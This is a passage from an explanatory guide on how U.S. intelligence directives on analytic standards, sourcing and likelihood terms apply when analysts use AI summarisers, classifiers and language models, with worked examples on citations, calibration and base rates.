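The section also misquotes ICD 203 as requiring awareness of one's own "assumptions and risks". The wording in ODNI's directive is "assumptions and reasoning", and neither of its later amendments changed that. The framework text that the U.S. Intelligence Community had online on 28 July 2020, five days after publication, already contained the mistake.

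The slip has no legal effect, because the framework cannot alter a directive. But anyone who learns the objectivity standard from the framework will miss the word most relevant to AI. Analysts can know all the risks of a summarising tool and still be unable to explain the reasoning behind a conclusion they took from it.

### Why the framework is not a checklist

The framework describes itself as "not a checklist" and warns that some of its concepts may not apply in every case. It does set a few unconditional requirements. Before deploying any system, agencies must test it for accuracy and be clear about who will maintain it. Those duties fall on the people who build and manage AI. Most of the rest of the text consists of questions.

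Many of the questions also make little sense to an analyst. One concerns "the parameters and weights you have chosen", which only a developer can answer. Another asks what information an agency should demand when it buys a system. An analyst may get all the answers from colleagues and still have no rule for the paragraph on the screen. The framework has no pass mark, so an answer that reveals a problem does not automatically stop anyone from using the tool.

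ODNI officials defended this approach when they released the documents. Huebner told reporters that the IC had to produce one text for its then 17 agencies, which had different missions and legal authorities, while the Pentagon was writing for a single department. The IC would begin with principles, add the framework as practical guidance, and then publish use cases showing how different agencies applied them. He called the framework a tool for a "consistent approach to reasoned judgment", FedScoop reported. Dean Souleles, then ODNI's chief technology adviser, thought it was too early for a long list of dos and don'ts because the IC still had to learn how the technology worked.

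This was a reasonable defence in 2020. A tool that transcribes phone calls and a tool that counts aircraft fail in different ways, so a detailed rule for one would probably be wrong for the other. A common set of questions also produces records that outsiders can compare. When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies were following the framework, Huebner pointed to its guidance on documentation, C4ISRNET reported. Lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could examine the resulting records.

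The defence is weaker now. The Intelligence Community's public list of AI guidance does not include the promised use cases, although agencies may have classified ones. Souleles also relied on a technical limit that no longer holds. He said that a computer could count the aircraft on a runway but could not explain why there were fewer than the day before, or what the leaders who moved them intended. Analysts would therefore keep making the judgments because no machine could. A language model can now suggest several reasons for the missing aircraft in seconds, and the CIA plans to have AI help draft key judgments. The IC now has to decide which judgments a person should make even when a machine can offer one, and the framework leaves that decision to each agency.

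### An example: summarising 400 reports

Suppose an analyst has until tomorrow morning to write two pages on whether a foreign government can keep its army supplied with fuel. A search returns 400 reports, including intercepts, diplomatic cables, press articles and reports from human sources. The analyst asks an approved language model for a five-page summary, reads it, opens some of the reports and writes the paper.

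The agency should have answered some of the framework's questions before the analyst opened the tool. It should have tested the model and documented what its developers did and did not design it for. If they designed it to summarise press articles, the analyst needs to know, because human-source reports often depend on careful wording about who saw what. The table shows how the analyst might answer the questions specific to this task and what would remain undecided.

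| Question in the framework | A reasonable answer | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Could a method without AI do the job at lower risk? | Not by tomorrow morning | Whether the analyst should still read the most important reports in full |
| When should a human step in? | Before the summary goes into the analysis | How many of the 400 reports to open |
| Who is the accountable human? | The analyst for the paper, a manager for the tool | Who answers for a report that the summary left out |
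| What must that person know? | How often the tool misstates similar reports | What error rate is too high, and what to do if nobody has measured it |
| How did anyone verify the results independently? | A colleague compared some passages with the originals | Whether a second model could do this instead |
| How would the analyst answer "How do you know this?" | By pointing to the underlying reports | Whether the analyst must have read them |

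A further question, on how to mark AI outputs, would apply to the summary itself.

How many errors a check can find depends heavily on how many reports the analyst opens. Suppose the summary misstates eight of the 400 reports. An analyst who compares 20 randomly chosen reports with the summary has about a two-in-three chance of missing all eight. With 100 reports, the chance falls to about one in ten, but checking that many could use up most of the time the tool saved. In both cases, the analyst could truthfully record that a human stepped in before the results went into analysis.

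The analyst might do better to open the reports behind the paper's main judgment than to check a random sample, since errors there would do the most damage. That would show whether the summary misstated a supporting report, but it would not turn up contrary reports that the summary left out. To find those, the analyst would have to search the 400 reports separately for evidence against the judgment. ICD 203 supports such a search, because its objectivity standard requires analysts to consider contrary information. The framework's questions about completeness and bias also support it, but they mostly concern the data the system relies on.

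The same gap can appear in a single sentence of the finished paper. Suppose the analyst writes that fuel deliveries to the army's northern units have stopped. The summary cited three reports for this, and the analyst opened only one. One report may be enough if it is a clear satellite image of empty depots, but far too little if it is a rumour from a source with no direct access. A good analyst would probably see the difference, but the framework would not prompt a hurried one to check.

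### Whether version 1.0 is still current

As of December 2026, the framework online is still Version 1.0, dated June 2020. Huebner told reporters to expect further versions as the IC learned more about its uses of AI and the technology matured, but the IC has published none.

The switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" changed only the name on the IC's list of guidance. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the executive order behind the switch, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* of 29 September, leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

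The IC has supplemented the framework instead of revising it, adding interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. In March 2026, ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). It is unclear whether that project will affect the ethics documents.

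If ODNI replaces the 2020 principles and framework, the rules that refer to them will not need rewriting, because ODNI's ICD 505 already covers "successor documents" and an act of Congress from December 2022 covers "any successor guidance". The act, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the Director to keep the IC's AI policies consistent with the principles in the two documents. The Director must review or revise certain AI policies every year, but Congress set no such timetable for the ethics documents.

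The act binds the Director and places no duty on individual analysts. It also constrains agencies only loosely where the guidance consists of questions. An agency could answer the question of where and when a human should step in by requiring its analysts to check every machine summary against the original reports, or by letting each analyst decide whether to check.

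## Citing an AI system as a source

An analyst who has checked a model's summary against the original reports must still decide whether to cite the reports, the model or both in the endnote. ICD 206, the sourcing directive, answers much of that question, although its 2015 text predates modern language models. In it, ODNI defined a source as an originator or "discrete parcel of data or information" that contributes to or affects the basis for analysis. The examples include a book, a database and a tweet, and a page of machine-written summary fits the definition just as well.

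### How ICD 206 lets readers check a source

ICD 206 applies to "covered" products, the types that agencies register with ODNI because they convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. These products need numbered endnotes, called source reference citations. The analyst adds one whenever the text names a source, or whenever a specific part of the analysis, such as a judgment or an alternative hypothesis, depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, title, date and classification, with an identifier precise enough to retrieve it. A reader with the right clearance can then check whether the source contains what the product attributes to it.

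An appended reference citation is an optional note for material that adds context but supports no particular conclusion. The analyst must explain in the note why they included it, and one acceptable reason is to record the use of an "analytic technique". Analysts may not add these notes only to show how widely they searched.

A source descriptor briefly states what affects a source's quality or credibility, such as its access, its possible bias or the age of its information. It helps readers decide how much to rely on the source. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the report itself, and if they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. If a report describes "a source with indirect access and a good record" and a model shortens this to "a reliable source", an analyst who copies the shorter version has altered the descriptor and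 broken the rule, probably without noticing.

ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the sources as a group. It covers their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. A reader can use it to tell whether five endnotes amount to five independent pieces of evidence. AI can make that harder to establish, because two news sites that seem to corroborate a casualty figure may both have taken it from the same chatbot, and there may be no evidence for it.

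An endnote should also point to the "most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. For a machine summary, that is normally the report it summarizes. Outsiders cannot see how well agencies follow this rule, because agencies must remove sourcing information from covered products before releasing them to the public.

### What ICS 206-01 added for AI

The December 2024 standard, ICS 206-01, gave analysts specific instructions for citing AI. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced a nonpublic 2017 document. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, which has a series of articles explaining the sourcing rules to practitioners.

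According to Zubic's guide *ICS 206–01*, the standard has citation rules for machine learning (in which software learns patterns from examples), computer vision, and generative AI. His checklist for citing them includes the name of the tool or system, the model's version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. For generative systems, the wording of the prompt also matters. Pangea Research explains that citations need this detail because the same model can give meaningfully different results with a different prompt or different settings.

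Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the system detects. Suppose a set of satellite images contains 100 missile launchers, and a classifier marks 90 objects, of which 72 are launchers. Its precision is 72 out of 90, or 80%, and its recall is 72 out of 100, or 72%. An analyst needs the precision to judge whether a detection is real, and needs the recall before writing that a base has no launchers, because the classifier missed 28 of the 100.

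Both figures depend on the confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the system reports a detection. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on how common the object is. A classifier that flags 90% of images containing a launcher and 1% of those without one has a precision of about 99% on a test set where half the images contain launchers. If only 100 of 100,000 images contain launchers, it flags 90 of those and 999 others, so its precision falls to about 8%. Giving only the 99% figure would mislead a reader, so a citation should also describe the test data.

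The other elements have limits too. Commercial developers often disclose little about a model's training data, so an analyst may be able to report only the company's general description. Precision and recall are harder to apply to a written summary, because someone would first have to count how many statements in the summary have support in the reports and how many of the reports' important points it includes.

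*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the data company Babel Street, presents a descriptor for generative AI as the standard's own example. The descriptor names an invented platform, "TalkXYZ", and reproduces a prompt for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The rest of the endnote may give the version and date. But ICD 206 defines a descriptor as an account of what affects or indicates a source's quality, and a reader cannot tell from this one whether anyone opened the National Geographic articles, or whether they exist.

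### AI as a source, a tool or a method

Pangea Research reads ICS 206-01 as treating AI tools as sources, with a model's training data corresponding to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations. The comparison is useful when the model itself supplies the claim. It works less well when the analyst gives the model twelve reports to summarise, because the relevant access is then that of the people and sensors behind those reports, and a high accuracy rate for the model does not make a rumour in them reliable.

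ICD 206 does not sort AI by role, but its rules lead to different citations depending on what the system did.

| Role of the AI | Example | What the endnote should point to | What to record about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source that supplies a claim | A product describes how a foreign government's chatbot answers questions about Taiwan | The saved answer | System, version, date and full prompt |
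| Tool that finds or translates a source | A model translates a newspaper article | The article in its original language | The translation system, and whether a linguist checked the passage |
| Method that produces an inference | A model estimates a harvest from satellite images | The images or dataset, and the saved estimate | Version, settings, and error rate on similar cases |

In the chatbot example, the model's answer is the most original source because the answer is the subject. The prompt is essential there, as the questions are in a report of any interview. An analyst who asks a chatbot how many tanks a country owns has a much weaker source, because the model may answer from patterns it learned in training, with no document behind the number. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, an article on how intelligence law applies to these models, points out that it is difficult and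 often impossible to retrieve or isolate an individual data point from a model. The endnote could direct readers to the saved answer but not to the evidence for it. The analyst should treat the number as a lead and look for a document that contains it.

Machine translation falls under an existing rule about intermediaries. According to Pangea Research, when a provider of public or commercial information is not its original source, ICS 206-01 calls for the citation to include details such as who created the data, where it is hosted and what changes anyone made to it. A machine translation is one such change. A reader who doubts a translated phrase needs the original to check it, although the phrase "suitable for analysis" in ICD 206's rule on original sources might seem to let an analyst cite the English text alone.

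Search tools rarely need an endnote, since the analyst can cite the reports they return. They do need one when the analyst relies on a search that found nothing. If a product states that no report mentions a mobilisation, the claim depends on the search having worked, and a tool that misses a quarter of relevant reports is weak support for it. The search is then part of the analyst's method, so the reader needs to know what it covered, which terms the analyst used and how much it tends to miss.

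In *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) similarly distinguishes "AI-facilitated" outputs, where software automates work that analysts could do themselves more slowly, from "AI-generated" outputs, which come from semi-autonomous techniques and which analysts often could not have produced alone. Analysts can replicate AI-facilitated outputs, so citing the underlying material is largely sufficient. With AI-generated outputs, a reader may be unable to get from the data to the result without the model, so the citation has to describe the model in more detail. Summaries by language models don't fit neatly into either category, because any analyst could summarise twelve reports by hand, but the model does it with a statistical technique whose steps nobody can follow line by line.

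### A worked example: a troop figure

Suppose an analyst gives a language model twelve reports on a foreign army and asks how many troops are near the border. The summary puts the number at about 12,000, and the analyst uses the figure in a product with this endnote:

> Model A, version 3, 9 May. Prompt: "Summarise these reports and state how many troops are near the border."

The endnote shows which software the analyst used and what the analyst typed, but it does not identify the twelve reports. The reader therefore cannot find out who counted the troops, when, or how well placed that person was to know. The endnote would look the same whether the number came from a satellite image, a rumour or the model's own error.

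To write a better endnote, the analyst has to find the report that contains the figure. It turns out to be an account from a human source, and it does not say what the summary said. The new endnote reads:

> [Classification of this note] Agency B, report 0417, "Northern district: planned reinforcement", 4 May, page 2. [Classification of the passage and of the report] Source descriptor: a human source with indirect access, repeating what an army officer said in late April. AI use: Model A, version 3, summarised this report and eleven others on 9 May and wrongly gave the planned strength as the current strength. The analyst took the figure directly from the report.

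The product's text also has to change, from "About 12,000 troops are near the border" to "The army plans to have 12,000 troops near the border by the end of June, according to a source with indirect access." When the text cites a source directly, ICD 206 calls for it to include the descriptor, so the reader can see how weak the evidence is without turning to the endnotes.

It is debatable whether the note on AI use belongs in the endnote. Once the analyst has taken the figure from the report, the figure no longer depends on the summary. ODNI also wants sourcing that avoids "exhaustive source listings", and a note in every endnote would soon become clutter. But the model may have influenced which reports the analyst opened. If it did so throughout the product, one sentence in the source summary statement would be more informative than a dozen repeated notes. Knowing about a model's mistake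 that the analyst has corrected is probably more useful to the team that maintains the tool than to the reader.

The figure might also not appear in any of the twelve reports. The model could have added 5,000 troops from one report, 4,000 from another and 3,000 from a third. In that case the total is an inference, and the analyst should cite all three reports, show the addition and check whether any of them counted the same brigade.

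### Why a prompt does not make an output reproducible

Readers often can't check the inadequate endnote by entering the same prompt, because a language model's output can vary between runs. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model has a 70% chance of writing "12,000 troops" and a 30% chance of writing "up to 12,000 troops", two runs of the same prompt will produce different wordings, with different meanings, 42% of the time.

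An operator can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the software to pick the most probable word every time. Small rounding differences between computers, or between busy and quiet periods on the same computer, can still change which word it picks when two are almost equally probable. Larger differences come from changes outside the prompt. The developer may have updated the model under the same name, or the agency may have changed the hidden instructions that the software adds to each request. If the model searches a database before it answers, new reports will have arrived since the first run. An endnote listing the version, the settings and the documents supplied makes a similar result more likely on a second run but does not guarantee an identical one.

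A model can give the same wrong answer every time, for example by misreading "planned" as "current", so reproducing its output doesn't show that a figure is right. Analysts can check the figure by opening the report. McMahon proposes a better test for AI tools: the analyst should be able to recreate the finding from the source documents.

Guides outside government take a similar view of AI output. UBC Library's *Generative AI and ChatGPT* advises university users to treat it as a source that nobody can recover, or like a personal communication. *Influencing the AI Source Layer*, by projectosint, recommends first saving the answer, along with the prompt, the date, the model and any web addresses cited in the answer.

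ICD 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of any changeable or short-lived source that analysts cite, such as a web posting, a phone conversation or the transcript of a chat session, for at least one year. This wording covers a session with an AI model, though it was presumably written with chats between people in mind. For a product with a stated time horizon, such as a National Intelligence Estimate, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter.

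Investigating a failure can take more than a year. The Senate committee published its findings on the Iraq estimate 21 months after the estimate appeared. If an ordinary product with no time horizon rested on a model's answer, the agency could have lawfully deleted that answer by the time investigators asked for it. The product and its endnotes would survive, because agencies must keep those as documents of record. Investigators could not retrieve the source if the endnote cited only the model, but they probably could if it cited the original report.

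### How often models' citations support their claims

Many AI tools now attach citations to their answers, which makes it easier to find the original report. Studies from 2025 found that these citations often did not support the statements they were attached to. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and compared each statement with the sources cited for it. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

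Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, even a five-statement answer would be fully supported only about one time in six, but roughly half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported. A fully supported answer is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be too.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit et al., 2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" systems and found that between 40% and 80% of their citations were accurate, depending on the system.

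These rates do not apply directly to an intelligence agency's tools in late 2026, because the developers have since released newer models and the tests used public questions and the open web. Invented citations are easier to catch when a tool may cite only from a fixed set of reports, since ordinary software can reject a report number that does not exist, but such software cannot easily check whether a genuine report supports the sentence attached to it. In the troop example, the model could have cited report 0417 correctly and still have presented a plan as a fact. An agency would have to measure that kind of error on its own reports by having analysts check a sample of sentences against the cited passages.

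### Classified models and classified reports

The rules are least specific for much of the IC's most sensitive work. ICS 206-01 covers publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, which is intelligence derived only from those two. An official of the OSINT Foundation, a group for open-source practitioners, told Federal News Network that the standard applies to all-source analysis across the IC. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* also lists all-source products among those the standard covers. An all-source product must therefore presumably follow the standard when it cites open material. It is much less clear that the AI rules apply when an agency's own model summarises secret reports from human sources.

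A commercial model running on a classified network is harder to categorize. The standard's definition of commercially available information, as quoted by Pangea Research, includes data that companies provide at a government's request. A fact the model learned from its developer's training data might qualify, but a summary of secret cables would not, because its information came from the cables. A single paragraph of output could contain both, with nothing to show the analyst which is which.

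ICD 206 still applies to the finished product in all these cases, so the analyst must cite the underlying reports. There is no set format for describing the model, but a further standard under ICD 206 could supply one. ODNI's archived list of directives shows only ICS 206-01 under ICD 206, although agencies may have unpublished internal rules.

ICD 505 provides for some of the information such a format would need. The directive requires agencies to maintain "data traceability" between an AI system's inputs and outputs, as far as practicable. It also provides for a central registry of the IC's AI models and for minimum standards on documenting their training data. An endnote could therefore cite a model's registry entry instead of listing its parameters in every product. The endnote would be shorter, and readers elsewhere in the IC could look up the model unless its entry was exempt from general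 access.

Classification gives analysts another reason to cite the original report. Some models can reproduce parts of the data they have processed. If officials decide that a model could reasonably reveal classified data, ICD 505's default is to mark its output at the highest classification of anything it has been exposed to. A summary of a secret cable could then be marked top secret because the model had once processed top-secret reports. Staff may apply a different marking where classification guidance supports it. But an analyst who works from the cable and cites it avoids the problem, so readers with only a secret clearance can still use the product.

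## Likelihood, analytic confidence and model scores

A good endnote tells readers where a claim came from, but they also need to know how likely the claim is and how solid the evidence for it is. Under ICD 203, analysts should state these separately for major judgments. AI systems often supply a score, such as "0.90" beside a detected missile launcher, which a hurried analyst could mistake for the likelihood of the claim or the strength of the evidence.

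### The seven likelihood bands

Likelihood is how probable an event or development is. ODNI requires analytic products that express likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, which share the same seven probability bands.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
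| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use one set of likelihood terms. A product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same assessment of probability.

The bands differ in width, from four percentage points at each end to 25 for "likely" and "unlikely". Neighbouring bands share an edge, so an analyst could describe a 20% chance as "very unlikely" or "unlikely". No term covers a chance below 1% or above 99%, which is a problem for tools that search thousands of images for something rare. The sets also leave out common words such as "possible" and "may". If a machine-written draft includes "an attack is possible", the analyst has to decide which band the evidence supports.

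ICD 203 does not forbid percentages, but it requires analysts to use its official likelihood terms. Writing "unlikely (about 27%)" therefore appears to comply, while writing only "27%" probably does not.

### What analytic confidence means

Analytic confidence is how well founded the analyst thinks a judgment is. Under ICD 203, it "may be based on the logic and evidentiary base" behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive mentions confidence levels, such as "high confidence," but does not define them or require analysts to use them.

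Two judgments can have the same likelihood but very different levels of confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a foreign election between two candidates might also give each a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because one good opinion poll could change the estimate substantially.

A product that uses a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. This sentence breaks the rule:

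> We have high confidence that the army will very likely attack before June.

A reader can't tell whether "high confidence" describes the evidence or makes the attack more probable than "very likely" alone would. A compliant version uses two sentences:

> The army will very likely attack before June. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because two independent intercepts support it but we have no reporting from inside the general staff.

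In a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released under the Freedom of Information Act, researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for choosing between them, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". They also argued that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not fully separable, because the same factors matter to both. In one of their invented examples, an analyst writes that a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow but expresses low confidence. The researchers called this nonsensical, since evidence weak enough for low confidence can't normally support a probability above 95%. They offered the IC four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing.

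Readers still confuse probability with confidence when the two are stated in separate sentences. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. In principle, a lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities a reader considers plausible without moving its centre. Instead, confidence levels affected participants' probability estimates more than the width of their ranges. The analysts conflated probability and confidence as consistently as the other participants.

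### What a model score measures

A typical image classifier computes a raw value for each category, such as "launcher" or "lorry", and then rescales the values so that they add up to one. The resulting model scores look like probabilities, but the rescaling does not guarantee that they match how often the system is right.

Whether they match is a question of calibration. A system is well calibrated if, among all the outputs with a given score, the share that are correct equals the score:

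> P(correct | score = s) = s

Suppose an agency checks 1,000 detections with scores of about 0.90 and finds that 700 are launchers. The scores are too high, and the agency should read a score of 0.90 on similar images as a 70% chance that the object is a launcher.

Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. If 2% of the scenes in a region contain a launcher, a tool that gave every scene a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated there but would not help anyone find a launcher. An agency therefore also has to test whether the tool scores scenes with launchers higher than scenes without them.

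The test cases have to resemble the case at hand. A classifier calibrated on summer images of desert bases may give misleading scores in a snow-covered forest, and a good test result can go out of date as armies change their vehicles and camouflage. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, cites 2022 research in which machine learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases.

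Even a calibrated score isn't a measure of analytic confidence. An inflatable decoy might score 0.99 because it looks exactly like a launcher. The classifier has no information about the adversary's habit of using decoys, the age of the image or a defector's report that the unit left last week. An analyst has to consider all three when deciding how well founded the judgment is.

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. They can use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, but these measure wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between "12,000 troops" and "twelve thousand soldiers", which lowers the score for each even though they mean the same thing. Developers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but this is slower and still gives a high score to a mistake that the model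 repeats. Or they can ask the model to rate its own confidence. When a product reports that "the model was 80% confident", the number is hard to interpret unless the product also identifies the method used.

### From an alert to a likelihood

Suppose a detector catches 90% of targets and gives false alarms on 5% of scenes without a target. Only 2% of scenes contain a target. The detector raises an alert, and the analyst wants to know how likely the scene is to contain a target.

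Out of 1,000 scenes, 20 contain a target, and the detector flags 18 of them. The other 980 scenes produce 49 false alarms. That makes 67 alerts, of which 18 are right, or about 27%. The same calculation as a formula is:

> P(target | alert) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

In ICD 203's terms, a target is "unlikely". An analyst who matched the 90% in the detector's documentation to a band would have written "very likely", which is three bands too high. The 90% is correct, but it is the chance of an alert when a target is present, and the reader needs the chance that a target is present when there is an alert.

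The 27% is the detector's precision on these scenes, and it changes with how common targets are, known as the base rate.

| Scenes that contain a target | Chance that an alert is right | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | almost no chance |
| 2% | 27% | unlikely |
| 10% | 67% | likely |
| 30% | 89% | very likely |

The same alert from the same detector can therefore justify four different likelihood terms. Choosing the base rate is partly a matter of judgment. The analyst might use the rate for the whole country, or the higher rate for scenes within a few kilometres of a known missile garage. Because the likelihood depends on this choice, the choice is the kind of assumption that products should state under ICD 203.

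The detector's error rates are uncertain too. If the true false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 5%, the chance of a target after an alert would be 48% ("roughly even chance"), and if it were 10%, the chance would be 16% ("very unlikely"). An agency that measured the rate on a few dozen scenes could not rule out a rate of 2% or 10%. The statement of analytic confidence is the place to explain that the estimate rests on few cases.

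A second alert from a detector of this quality would raise the chance of a target from 27% to 87% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. But if a water tanker with a long cylindrical body triggered a false alert on Monday, it will probably trigger another from the same detector on Tuesday, so the second alert would add very little.

Only 2 of the 933 scenes without an alert contain a target. That is a chance of about 0.2%, below the bottom of ICD 203's scale, but the detector would still miss 200 targets across 100,000 scenes.

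### How readers interpret the official terms

When an analyst writes "unlikely" to mean 27%, the reader has to infer a number close to 27% from the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from published US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. Of the remaining participants, some could click to open ICD 203's table, others could see a term's range by moving the mouse over it, and the rest saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

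With words alone, participants' ranges overlapped the official bands by 32% on average. The clickable table raised this to only 39% and the mouse-over to 40%, partly because fewer than half of the participants used either feature. Brackets raised it to 66%, and increased the share of best estimates that fell inside the official band from 59% with words alone to 82%.

Readers had more trouble with "unlikely" than with the other three terms tested. Their average best estimate was 29%, very close to the 27% in the detector example, but individual estimates varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how any one reader understands the term.

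The overlap measure was strict. A reader who took "roughly even chance" to mean 48–52% would score only 40% against the official 45–55%, even though the reader's range falls entirely within the official one. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data with a less strict measure in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). Agreement was higher in every group, but the advantage of brackets remained.

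In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested whether forecasts need probability words at all. They showed 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, using NATO's five-step scale, on which "likely" means 60–90%. When the forecast gave only the word, 40% of participants' best estimates fell in the intended range, compared with 69% when it gave the numbers, with or without the word.

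In the words-only group, the typical estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. More than a third of that group answered between 49% and 51%, perhaps to mean "I don't know". The forecast's wording may have contributed, since it concerned the chance that "half of these civilians" would survive or die. But the groups given numbers read the same phrase and gave far fewer answers in that range.

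Professionals also interpret probability terms differently from the official definitions. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. Their median reading of "likely" was 70%, which is within ICD 203's band. Their median for "remote chance" was 30%, but the British scale that uses the term sets a limit of 5%, as ICD 203 does for "remote". They also read "remote chance" as more probable than "highly unlikely", which reverses the intended order. English was not their first language, so the result may not apply to American readers, but the United States shares intelligence with many allies whose first language is also not English.

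One remedy is to fit the bands to how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such scales from analysts' interpretations in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), and found that people understood them better than the official American and British ones. Adding the number in brackets is simpler and would not require ODNI to change the scale.

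A reader who has to calculate with a probability, for example to work out the chance that at least one of two convoys carries weapons, should find "unlikely (about 27%)" more useful than "unlikely (20–45%)". In experiments by Mandel, Tran and colleagues, reported in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people calculated more accurately with single probabilities than with words, while ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" were no better than words. However, a single figure can make the evidence seem more precise than it is, so it needs a clear statement of confidence beside it.

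### How language models use probability words

An analyst who asks a language model for a draft also depends on how the model uses probability words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some of these words but not others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model converted eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and the paper compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

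The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. A reader who sees "unlikely" in a model's draft may therefore assume a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent, but their numbers still tended to be higher than people's.

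Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the model to turn that word back into a number. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, worse than the 25 points expected from answering "50" every time. Even a five-point error can matter on ICD 203's scale, where "roughly even chance" is only ten points wide.

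Some models also fail to use stronger words for stronger evidence. *IDEA* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen-3 on 7,680 pairs of cases. In each pair, the stronger case had every factor favouring an outcome that the weaker case had, plus at least one more. The models rated the stronger case at least as likely as the weaker one in 87.6% of pairs, and less likely in the rest. The larger models made fewer of these errors.

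None of this shows whether a model's words match how often it is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested this on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both now old models. They collected human readings of 115 expressions of uncertainty, such as "toss-up" and "definite", and used them to score the models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and medicine. In seven of eight combinations of model and subject, more doubtful wording went with wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the wording was a worse guide than chance.

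The researchers then assigned each expression the number that best fit how often the model's answers were correct when it used that expression, rather than assuming that a model's "likely" means what people mean by it. An agency could do the same with its own tools and reports. If a model's "very likely" statements were right 65% of the time, analysts would know to treat them as "likely". The agency would have to repeat the work for each new model, and the result would hold only for similar questions.

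A drafting tool could avoid part of the problem by asking the model for a percentage and using ordinary software to convert it to the matching ICD 203 term. This would keep the terms consistent with the percentages, although the percentages would still need testing.

### Whether models admit that they do not know

Declining to answer is sometimes the most useful response. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives models that option. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

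The share of a model's answers that are right depends on how many questions it can answer correctly as well as on its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 60%. It answers 24 of the other 40 wrongly and leaves 16 unanswered, so about 71% of the answers it gives are right. A second model answers only 40 questions correctly but has a rate of 5%. It gives three wrong answers, so about 93% of its answers are right. An analyst who wants leads might prefer the first model, but the second is safer for a figure that will go into a product.

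The models answer the test questions without documents, so the rates may differ when a model answers from a set of intelligence reports. An agency could adapt the test by adding questions whose answers are not in the reports and counting how often the model answers anyway.

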